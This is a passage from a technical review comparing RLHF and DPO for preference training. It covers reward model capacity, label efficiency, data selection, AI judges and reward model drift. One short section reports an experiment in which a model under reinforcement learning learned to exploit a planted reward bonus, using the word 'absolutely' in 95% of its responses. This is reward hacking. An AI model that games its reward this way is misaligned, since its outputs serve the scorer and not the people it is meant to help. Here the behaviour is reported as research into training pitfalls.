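Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when the extra stage of training a reward model helps. They rate a trained model by the true reward of its responses, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. They first assume unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, so only a lack of capacity can cause errors. A reward model lacks capacity if no setting of its weights gives the true reward, and a language model lacks it if no setting gives the ideal behaviour.

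| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the ideal behaviour** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win |

One of their examples shows how RLHF can outperform direct training. A prompt has three possible responses. A and B each have a reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 1. The language model can't adjust the three probabilities independently. It has one adjustable number, x, between −4 and 4, which raises A's log-probability relative to C's by x/2 and lowers B's by the same amount.

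This model cannot raise the probabilities of A and B together, which would be ideal. Labels comparing A with C push x up, labels comparing B with C push it down equally, and labels comparing A with B are evenly split. DPO therefore leaves x at 0, and the model still writes C a third of the time, for an average reward of 8. RLHF first learns the true reward, then optimises for the best behaviour the model can produce, which is to favour A at the expense of B. At x = 4, the probabilities are 0.87 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.12 for C, and the reward after the penalty is 9.9. Collecting fresh comparisons during training does not help DPO here. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO ends at x = 0 even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to RLHF's objective.

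If the same limitation applies to the reward model instead, DPO performs better. Suppose the language model can give A, B and C any probabilities, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best fit to the labels then gives all three the same score, so reinforcement learning has no reward differences to optimize and the language model stays at the reference. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so it still lowers the probability of C.

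When the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, RLHF and ordinary DPO give the same result, and DPO with fresh comparisons can beat both. When their limitations differ, the result depends on which method learned the better reward, because DPO, like RLHF, produces the best model for the reward it learns, even though that reward is implicit.

Shi and colleagues think the language model is usually more likely than the reward model to fall short, because it has a harder thing to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, while a language model has to set the probability of each token before the rest of the response exists. For example, the word "I" can open a refusal to discuss anxiety ("I'm sorry, but…") or a supportive answer ("I'm sorry to hear that…"). To give "I" the right probability, the model needs to account for every way the response might continue, how likely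 the reference model makes each continuation, and how each would score. They think this is why developers can use a small reward model but not a small language model.

### Why a reward model can need fewer labels

With a limited number of labels, DPO can do worse even if neither model lacks capacity. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens, a followed by b. Each token comes with d features, numbers that describe it, which the vector ψ collects. The true reward is

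$$r(a,b) = \beta\left[ w_{\text{sparse}} \cdot \psi(a) + \psi_1(a,b) \right], \qquad \psi_1(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + w_{\text{dense}} \cdot \psi(a)$$

Only k of the d weights in $w_{\text{sparse}}$ are nonzero, and k is much smaller than d. The second part of the reward is a single feature of the second token, but that feature also depends on the first token through $w_{\text{dense}}$, whose weights may all be nonzero.

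The reward model receives the whole response, so its inputs include $\psi_1(a,b)$, which already contains the dense part. It has to learn only the k weights in $w_{\text{sparse}}$. The language model chooses a first, then chooses b from all possible second tokens. At that point $w_{\text{dense}} \cdot \psi(a)$ is the same for every b, and adding the same amount to every option does not change their probabilities. The language model can therefore account for the dense part only when it chooses a, where it must learn $w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}}$, which can have d nonzero weights.

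When only k of d features matter, the reward model's squared error falls in proportion to (k log d)/n, where n is the number of labelled pairs, and DPO's falls in proportion to d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, while d is 1,000. DPO would then need around 14 times as many labels to reach the same error, if the constants in the two bounds were equal.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and both methods start with the correct weights for the second token. In the reference model, the second token is independent of the first. Each labelled response consists of one token written twice, and the features of the labelled pairs vary by similar amounts in every direction. The theorem does not directly cover responses of three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and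 colleagues, 2026) builds on this result but calls such constructions stylised, and uses it only as a reason to take reward models seriously.

The reward model's error bound of (k log d)/n applies to an estimator that searches for the best combination of k features, which quickly becomes impractical as d grows. A practical alternative penalises large weights, but its guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of (k log d)/n. This error bound is smaller than d/n only while n is below d²/(k log d), and the proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies only from around d² labels. The bounds therefore do not establish an advantage over DPO for the practical estimator. Ordinary reward model training uses neither technique, and its general guarantee is d/n, the same as DPO's.

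Real rewards may not be sparse enough for a large gap either. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, typical of an 8-billion-parameter model, k log d would be between 35% and 62% of d. Leaving constants aside, DPO would need only about 1.6 to 2.9 times as many labels as the reward model.

Their experiments agree with the theory, but they used GPT-2 Large, which at 774 million parameters is tiny by the standards of 2026. In one, they trained a reward model and a DPO model on the same 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a public safety dataset, and the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. In others, they created weak models by freezing some of the layers. RLHF with a perfect reward beat DPO when the language model was weak, while DPO won when the reward model was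 weak and when both models were weak. For these runs, another model served as the true reward and labelled fresh comparisons.

### Experiments on larger models

Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments favoured DPO. Shi and colleagues attribute one of DPO's wins over PPO to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data.

In 2024 Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They trained models with both methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and asked GPT-4 to choose between the answers. According to Zeng and colleagues, PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's consistent lead to large batches, rescaling the estimates of how much each token helped, and a reference model that slowly follows the model in training.

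They also explain how DPO can produce a model that favours responses no labelled pair contains. Suppose the reference model writes A or B with equal probability and never writes C, and the only label prefers A to B. The DPO loss is lowest when B's probability is zero, however the model divides its probability between A and C. A model that writes C 90% of the time therefore fits the label as well as one that always writes A. RLHF rules out C, because the penalty for writing something the reference model never writes is infinite. A real reference model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is finite, but it still applies to responses outside the labelled pairs.

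Raheja and Pochhi cite a more general theorem about the data each method needs to be sure of reaching the best model. DPO needs data that covers the responses of every model it might produce during training, while reinforcement learning needs data that covers only the best model's responses, because it samples and scores its own responses as it trains. Old pairs may cover a new model's responses poorly, so reusing them unchanged is riskier with DPO.

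Also in 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared the effects of training method and preference data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. According to Raheja and Pochhi, better preference data raised scores by up to 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO raised them by up to 2.5%. Based on these figures, a developer who could afford only one of the two should have bought better preference data.

The more recent comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues is unusually well matched. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same prompts, the same number of sampled responses and the same reward model to score them. DPO learned from responses the model wrote before training, while PPO and GRPO learned from responses it wrote during training. The table averages the results over four starting models. WildBench here compares answers to real user requests with those of Gemini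 2.5 Flash, on a scale from −100 to 100. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as avoiding commas, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| | WildBench | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −57.9 | 57.4% | 39.2% |
| DPO | −51.4 | 57.4% | 44.9% |
| PPO | −41.8 | 53.6% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | −36.8 | 49.9% | 50.1% |

On chat, GRPO gained more than three times as much as DPO. However, PPO only tied with DPO, at −51.8, on the base version of Llama. When the team repeated the runs with models that reason before answering, the three methods ranked in the same order by average WildBench and IFEval scores.

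On IFEval, by contrast, the methods that optimized the reward model's scores hardest lost the most, and DPO lost nothing on average. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the losses to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a response obeys an instruction like "do not use commas". Many rules in written policies are explicit requirements of this kind, so a developer who chose GRPO for its chat scores might end up with a model that people like better but that follows the rules less often.

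These results support Xu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning performs better than direct training, at least on chat with a good reward model. Google DeepMind also found that its own methods without a reward model were not competitive. Ivison and colleagues' point about data still stands. Bhaskar and colleagues did not repeat that comparison, but they found that results depended heavily on the reward model's quality and the choice of prompts.

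### Whether a reward model saves labels at a revision

Zhang and colleagues describe a reward model as a reusable evaluator of new responses. If that is right, a developer pays people once to train it and then uses it to score later models' responses. Bhaskar and colleagues showed that this can work across base models by using a published reward model built on Llama to train both Llama and Qwen models, without buying any human labels of their own. This is the best case for keeping a reward model when replacing a base model.

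The case for a reward model is weaker when the model being trained changes between rounds. A reward model can reduce the number of labels needed within a round, but Meta's weekly purchases of comparisons for Llama 2 suggest that it needs new labels before the next round. Researchers can correct a reward model for this shift, which reduces the need for new labels but doesn't eliminate it.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model to exploit the reward model's errors. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus to the score of any response that contained the word "absolutely". The bonus was half a standard deviation of the normal scores. Before training, 3% of responses contained the word. After 70 training steps the share was 19%, and after 100 it was 95%.

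When the written policy changes, an outdated rule in the reward model could act like that bonus. Suppose the reward model learned from labels that favoured refusing to discuss anxiety, and the new rules call for a supportive answer. It will keep scoring refusals higher, even across 60,000 fresh responses. To fix this, the developer has to correct the affected labels, retrain the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. With DPO, the developer corrects the same labels and runs DPO again. The reward model therefore doesn't reduce the labelling needed on the subject that changed. It remains useful for subjects that the revision didn't affect, provided the developer can tell which those are.

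A stronger objection to the argument is that DPO can use automatic scores too. The developer samples new responses from the current model, has an AI judge or an existing reward model choose the better one in each pair, and runs DPO on the result. This is essentially what Bhaskar and colleagues did in their DPO runs, which used no more human labels than their GRPO runs. The saving in human labels comes from the automatic scorer, which a developer can use without reinforcement learning.

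When the rules change, a developer can put the new written policy in an AI judge's prompt and use the judge the same day, whereas a reward model first needs new or corrected labels. The judge may still misapply the rules, so people have to check a sample of its decisions.

The choice also depends on the number of judgements needed. With 7,560 prompts, DPO can work with one comparison per prompt, or 7,560 in total. GRPO with eight responses per prompt needs about 60,000 scores during training. A small reward model can supply these quickly, but a large AI judge that rereads a long written policy each time would be slow and expensive. A developer who wants to use reinforcement learning may therefore still train a reward model on labels from the AI judge.

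DDO-RM, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, uses a reward model without reinforcement learning or DPO. It takes a fixed set of responses to a prompt and raises the target probability of those that score well. With the default step size of 1, two equally likely responses whose scores differ by 1 get targets of 73% for the higher-scoring one and 27% for the other. The language model is then trained towards these targets. In a first test on Pythia-410M, DDO-RM ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the test did not include PPO or GRPO with the same reward model, which Zhang and colleagues consider the fairer comparison.

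### Conditions that favour each route

Reinforcement learning with a reward model makes most sense for a developer who wants the best open-ended answers, has the compute to sample throughout training, and expects the written policy to stay stable for a few rounds. The reward model must be accurate on the current model's outputs. The case for this approach is stronger when human labels are scarce, because the GPT-2 experiments suggest that a reward model learns more from a small set of labels than DPO does. Using GRPO or RLOO avoids the extra memory that PPO needs for its critic.

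DPO suits developers who have little computing power or little experience with reinforcement learning, and those whose preference pairs already resemble the current model's responses. It is also safer when the reward model is weak, or when the written policy is mostly explicit requirements that a reward model cannot check. If the rules change often, using DPO with an AI judge avoids retraining a reward model each time.

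A developer who is unsure which method to use can run a small test. They can sample a few hundred new response pairs from the current model, have people label them under the current written policy, and measure how often the reward model agrees with the labels. They can then run DPO on the existing training data and check its implicit reward on the same pairs. A clearly more accurate reward model would favor reinforcement learning, but if it is no better, the extra computing is hard to justify. The final decision should still rest on the responses each method produces, because Chittepu and colleagues found that the model with the most accurate implicit reward did not write the best answers.

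## Getting more from each human label

Meta bought about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which few developers could afford to repeat after every revision. Within one round of collection, a developer can use fewer human labels by training only on the most useful pairs, by asking people only about pairs whose labels would be informative, or by having an AI judge label the easy pairs. Selecting pairs from a finished collection mainly saves computing time, because the developer has already paid for the labels. It gets more from the labelling budget only if the same labels produce a better model, or if the results show which pairs to buy next.

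### Choosing pairs to train on

Each label covers two responses, but for DPO the preferred one matters much more. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with responses that language models wrote and rated. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of them. The table shows the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Before DPO the win rate was 12.7%.

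| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the worst dispreferred response with a fairly good one lowered performance by 2.9 points, compared with 10.7 points for replacing the best preferred response with a low-quality one. A better preferred response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the gap separately. Widening the gap without changing the preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas improving the preferred responses at a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

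They explain this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. Let $p_w(y \mid x)$ be how often a response appears as the preferred one in the data and $p_l(y \mid x)$ how often it appears as the dispreferred one. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the best model is

$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

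If β is 1 and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, $p_l$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained model reproduces the preferred responses. In a related experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the best responses as the preferred ones and sampled the dispreferred ones from the model during training. DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation of the preferred responses. A developer who already has excellent answers may therefore gain little from comparing them with worse ones.

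If labellers never made mistakes, finding the best of five responses would take four comparisons, and finding both the best and the worst would take six. On these figures, the two extra comparisons would add one to three points, and they might be more useful on another prompt. However, a reward model ranked all the responses here, so "best" means the response it scored highest.

Near-ties are a separate problem, because even the narrow gaps in Pan and colleagues' data averaged more than a point on the reward model's scale. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings, which was below 1 for about half. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and the results got worse as the ratings got closer. They attribute the decline to likelihood displacement,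 but they did not hold the quality of the preferred response constant, so some of the decline may be the effect Pan and colleagues measured.

Many developers discard near-ties, the pairs whose two responses are close in quality. Pang and colleagues instead run DPO on the clearer pairs, starting with the easiest, and then train the model to imitate the preferred responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. This raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. But it lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 20.4% to 16.6%, so the improvement is less consistent than they claim. The results also depend on the cutoff between clear and close pairs. When they moved about 30,000 pairs to the imitation stage, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped to 3.8%, almost the same as before training.

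Imitation needs only one good response, so labellers could mark a near-tie as a tie without deciding which response is slightly better.

These studies treat a pair's value as a property of the pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that it depends on the model in training. They estimate the influence of a pair d by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on held-out pairs:

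$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla L_{\text{held-out}} \cdot \nabla \ell(d)$$

A preference pair's influence is positive when a training step on it would also reduce the loss on the held-out pairs. Training on the middle third of pairs, ranked by influence, worked better than training on the highest third. Training on the lowest third raised the held-out loss, while training on the highest third lowered it at first and then raised it, as the model widened its margins on a few pairs at the expense of the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to subjective labels, which make the held-out pairs an imperfect guide to what people want.

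Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours for a model of only 1 billion parameters. Two scores replaced it and together took five minutes to compute: the pair's margin under the model's implicit reward, and the difference between its loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the held-out pairs. Keeping only pairs in the middle range of both scores left 64% of the data for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on those pairs gave the model an AlpacaEval win rate of 87.1% against its pre-DPO version, compared with 78.4% for all the pairs, 75.9% for a random 64%, and 61.2% for the discarded pairs. Both scores depend on which response the labeller preferred, so a developer can compute them only after buying the label.

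Some evidence suggests that a preference pair's value depends on the model being trained. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues filtered the pairs by GPT-4's scores instead, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on Vicuna-Bench rose from 73.8% to 80.3%, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 62.1% to 52.2%. That benchmark has only 80 questions, so part of the difference may be chance. Their own method also selected more similar sets of pairs for models from the same family than for unrelated models. A developer who replaces the base model should therefore score the whole collection again, including the pairs that made the old model worse.

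Labels can also conflict. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from labels that each cover a single aspect of a response, such as honesty. Such labels are easier to give than an overall verdict, but nearly 30% of UltraFeedback's samples contain a conflict between aspects. The team trains a small reward model on the pairs labelled for each aspect, then uses it to judge the pairs labelled for other aspects.

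Suppose a labeller who judged only helpfulness preferred a supportive answer about anxiety to a refusal. Reward models for honesty, clarity and caution then compare the two answers on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores favour the supportive answer. If the scores are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, they add up to 0.6, so the other three aspects broadly support the label and the pair is worth keeping. If they were 0.1, 0.2 and −0.9, the sum would be −0.6 and the pair would be a candidate for removal.

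Llama-3.1-8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.1% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with the strongest support, compared with 21.1% when trained on all the pairs and 19.6% on a random 30%. Each pair still needed only one label. The advantage grew when more of the labels were made to conflict. At the highest level of conflict, the win rate was 24.7% with the selected pairs and 16.4% with all of them.

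Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat conflicts as errors in the data rather than real trade-offs between aspects, an assumption that suits some written policies badly. In the anxiety example, a reward model for caution that strongly favours the refusal may be scoring caution correctly. The written policy has to specify whether helpfulness should take priority anyway, and discarding the pair removes an example of that decision.

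The four teams agree that some pairs do more harm than good under the DPO loss, but they would discard different ones. Pang and colleagues consider pairs with a wide gap in ratings the best, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues remove those with the widest margins under the model's own implicit reward. These results are compatible if the two measures select different pairs. Both rules would keep a pair with a clear winner that the model has not yet learned to recognise. Nobody has compared all four rules on the same human labels. Most of the experiments used UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from language models, and AI judges scored the results.

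### Choosing which responses to ask about

A developer can also get more from each label by choosing which two responses a labeller compares. According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), earlier work of this kind reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. The paper's own algorithm, developed at Google DeepMind, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

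The experiments started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, an algorithm proposed two responses and received one label showing which was preferred. The experiments used 1,000 more prompts for tuning and another 1,000 for the final test, which measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

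All the choices in the experiment came from a simulator instead of human labellers. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into each response's probability of winning, and picked the winner at random according to those probabilities. A response with a 70% chance of winning therefore lost 30% of the time, as it might with real labellers.

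The team compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the labelled responses | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest trained version | From scratch every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | The current model, with the two responses picked at random | A small update after every batch of 64 |
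| Information-directed exploration | The current model, with the two responses picked for their expected informativeness | A small update after every batch of 64 |

In online RLHF, the current model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them. The algorithm first updates the reward model with the new labels. It then trains the language model on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. Finally, it samples responses to another 64 prompts and trains the language model on the reward model's scores, without any labels.

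Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version avoided the collapse but gave a worse final model. Asghari and colleagues solved the problem with a small change to the training signal. When the model learns from response Y in a comparison with Y′, the signal is

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where p is the reward model's probability that Y wins and ε is a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. Suppose p is 0.6. Without the nudge, the better response gets a signal of 0.1 and the worse one −0.1, so the upward and downward pushes are equal. If ε were 0.02, the signals would be 0.12 and −0.08, and the pair as a whole would become slightly more likely. This may work for the same reason as the supervised term that prevents likelihood displacement in DPO, since both stop the model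 from abandoning the responses it is learning from.

Information-directed exploration adds an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. It places 100 small networks on top of the shared network, and each predicts the labeller's choice. Each combines a fixed random part with a trained part, so their predictions differ until training on the labels makes them agree. Together, the small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters. The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm sends the labeller the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

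Disagreement among predictors is a better guide to which pairs to label than an average prediction near 50%. In a simplified case, three predictors all give the first response in one pair a 50% chance of winning, while for another pair they give it 10%, 50% and 90%. Both averages are 50%, but the predictors already agree that the first pair is a toss-up, so another label there would add little information. A label on the second pair would show which of them is wrong. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks whether a passage about drinking water expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

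The much-quoted gain of 1,000 times is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5 \left( \frac{n}{a} \right)^{-b}$$

for both their algorithm and offline RLHF, and extended the curves until 1 million labels with one matched 1 billion with the other. The experiment stopped at 200,000. For the gain to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at 1 million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for their algorithm as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230 times. Small errors in the fit therefore change the forecast a great deal.

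The tenfold gain was measured against offline RLHF, and developers would probably gain less in practice. Offline RLHF collects all its labels on the starting model's responses, while Meta and Anthropic already collected new comparisons as their models improved. Periodic RLHF is closer to what they did, and it also beat the offline version. The simulator applied one stable set of preferences and also judged the final test, whereas real labellers often disagree with each other. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 also requires about 310 updates, each of which has to wait for people to answer. That would take six years on a weekly schedule like Meta's, so labellers would have to work continuously with a model that keeps changing.

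The result also bears on the choice between DPO and a reward model. The team's best version without a reward model did better than offline RLHF but could not compete with online RLHF. The team does not describe the direct methods it tried in detail, so this is only weak evidence against a well-tuned online DPO. It is consistent with how the algorithm saves labels, though, because the algorithm needs a reward model to grade the extra responses.

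*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, the explorer, to help choose which responses to compare in a Nash method. Nash methods look for a model that no rival would beat in more than half of comparisons, after the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. They do not assume that every response has a score, so they can handle circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Nan and colleagues train the explorer to favour responses that the main model's latest update made more likely. For each prompt, they take one response from the explorer and one from a recent version of the main model, and compare each with four responses from the current model. This takes eight queries per prompt, compared with ten for INPO, an existing Nash method.

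With 20,000 prompts per round, their method used 320,000 queries over two rounds. It scored higher on all four chat benchmarks than INPO did after three rounds and 600,000 queries, though by only 1.1 points on one version of AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 on Arena-Hard. Training the explorer adds computing time, and two rounds took about 31 GPU-hours in the run they tracked, compared with about 22 for three rounds of INPO. A reward model answered the queries, and few developers could have people answer 16 queries per prompt over two rounds instead.

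Nan and colleagues also prove that INPO can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β, because it may never sample the responses that would reveal its mistakes. The proof uses a constructed worst case. In their experiments, INPO improved the model substantially with β at 0.0025, a value at which the worst case would require an infeasible number of samples.

### Leaving the easy cases to an AI judge

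An AI judge can label every pair cheaply, so the problem is finding the labels it got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find them without having people check everything. A general-purpose language model first labels all the pairs, using a prompt with a task description, the principles to apply and a few examples. The developer then trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score the same pairs.

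Most of the AI's labels on easy pairs are right, so the reward model learns mainly from those and its scores tend to contradict the labels that do not fit. The developer ranks the pairs by margin, which is the reward model's score for the AI's preferred response minus its score for the other one. Suppose that labels with margins above 2 are reliably correct. The developer accepts those labels and reverses the ones below −2 without human review, because the scores contradict them as strongly as they support the accepted ones. People start checking at −2 and move up through the pairs with slightly negative or near-zero margins. The developer adds their corrections to the accepted labels, trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

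This method matched the quality of full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels, both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on a set of Reddit summaries. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed those trained on all the human labels, perhaps because the process also removed some human labeling mistakes.

This method's weakness is that if the AI judge misreads a rule of the written policy the same way every time, the reward model learns the misreading and scores the wrong labels as confidently correct. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have people check a sample of the accepted labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data. For 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100, so a rule that affects 1% of pairs would appear in the sample no more than once on average. After a policy change, the developer should therefore also send people a sample of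 pairs to which the new rule applies, however confident the reward model is.

Routing hard pairs to people is compatible with Pang and colleagues' finding that difficult pairs harm DPO, because difficulty has a different meaning in each paper. Pang and colleagues mean responses of nearly equal quality, and paying for a more careful label on those achieves little. Human labels are worth most on pairs that any informed person would find easy but an AI judge gets wrong because it lacks information about the task. The ranking does not fully separate these pairs from near-ties, since the reward model's margin is small for both, so labellers still need a way to report a tie.

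### Written feedback from experts

For some tasks, only a few people are qualified to judge, and a preference alone leaves out much of what they know. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) have the expert write a critique as well as a score, and use the critiques to teach a cheaper AI grader. They train the model against that grader until the expert's scores stop improving or, in another version, for a fixed number of steps. The expert then critiques some of the new responses, the grader learns from the critiques, and training resumes.

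They tested this by having Qwen3-8B write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 plan alignment research experiments. The grader was the same model as the one being trained, and a stronger Claude Opus model stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores gave the largest improvement they could reach, but took on the order of 100,000 samples. The table shows how much of that improvement each method recovered and how many fewer expert samples it used.

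| Use of expert feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None, except to decide when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| Added to the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the grader on full critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Putting the expert's feedback in the grader's prompt helped with stories but not with research plans, where a grader without the feedback did at least as well. Fine-tuning worked on both. Graders that learned only from the expert's scores, without the written reasoning, were much easier for the model to exploit.

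The savings look smaller when people have to write the critiques. The prompt-based method used about 3,000 expert samples on stories, so a 50-fold saving implies that direct training would need about 150,000. Recovering 80% of the improvement would then take about 7,500 critiques, and recovering all of it about 50,000. At ten minutes each, 7,500 critiques would take 1,250 hours. Experts can also give a score faster than a critique, so a tenfold saving in samples reduces the hours only if a critique takes less than ten times as long as a score.

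Ye and Benton also tested two rules for choosing which responses the expert should critique. One picked the responses whose scores from the grader varied most, and the other picked those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither rule produced a better grader than random choice. This is a reason not to assume that Asghari and colleagues' gains will carry over, but the settings were very different. A prompt has room for only five or ten critiques, and two prompts written from the same critiques differed more than the selection rules did. Variation between one grader's repeated scores may also reflect random noise more than gaps in its knowledge. Asghari and colleagues' 100 trained predictors should capture those gaps better.

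Most of the expert's effort in the prompt-based method went into checking. Writing a set of grading instructions took ten critiques, while choosing among candidate instructions took 800 scored stories, and each check on whether training had gone too far took 100 more. The first set of instructions produced most of the improvement. After the model had trained for a few hundred steps, no new instructions restored the grader's original level of agreement with the expert.

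## Keeping preference data useful as the model changes

Even when the written policy stays fixed, stored preference pairs become less useful as training makes the model's responses less like the ones they compare. Developers can buy labels on new responses or try to make better use of the old pairs, and which works better depends partly on how good the model already is.

### Why correct labels stop helping

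With DPO, training on old preference pairs is mostly wasted. Suppose the model now gives a user with severe anxiety a supportive answer almost every time, and its remaining mistakes are leaving out the helpline. The stored pair compares a supportive answer with a refusal, so training on it lowers the probability of refusals, which the model has almost stopped writing, and doesn't teach the model to include the helpline.

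A reward model can give wrong scores as the model it scores changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with real annotators over 15 successive versions of a Meta chatbot for social conversation. Each time a new batch of comparisons arrived, the team trained a reward model on all the data so far and tested it on every batch, including later ones. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators; guessing would give 50%.

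| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was 11 to 16 points less accurate on the next batch than on the latest batch it was trained on. When annotators chatted with the model live instead of judging finished conversations, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%. Adding the new batch to the training data restored accuracy without lowering it much on older batches, which Nie and colleagues credit to annotation guidelines that hardly changed. The model changed between batches, but so did the prompts, which came from new user traffic, and the product, which gained features such as image generation.

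The drop might have happened even with more labels on old responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model usually cannot match people's preferences on every response, so training finds the best compromise for the responses in the data. Even with unlimited labels, the best compromise for the old model's responses is generally not the best one for the current model's.

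Conversation prompts also go out of date, because they contain the model's earlier replies. Nie and colleagues compared training the same starting model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on the recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement among people who used the chatbot. Reinforcement learning prompts need no labels, so a developer can refresh them cheaply.

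### Repeated DPO

Repeated DPO, which papers usually call iterative DPO, replaces the pairs as the model improves. Each round has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The current model writes several responses to each prompt in a new set.
2. **Label.** A person, a reward model or an AI judge picks a preferred and a dispreferred response.
3. **Train.** The developer runs DPO on the new pairs, sometimes mixed with old ones.
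4. **Reset.** The trained model becomes the reference model for the next round. Some developers skip this step and keep the original reference.

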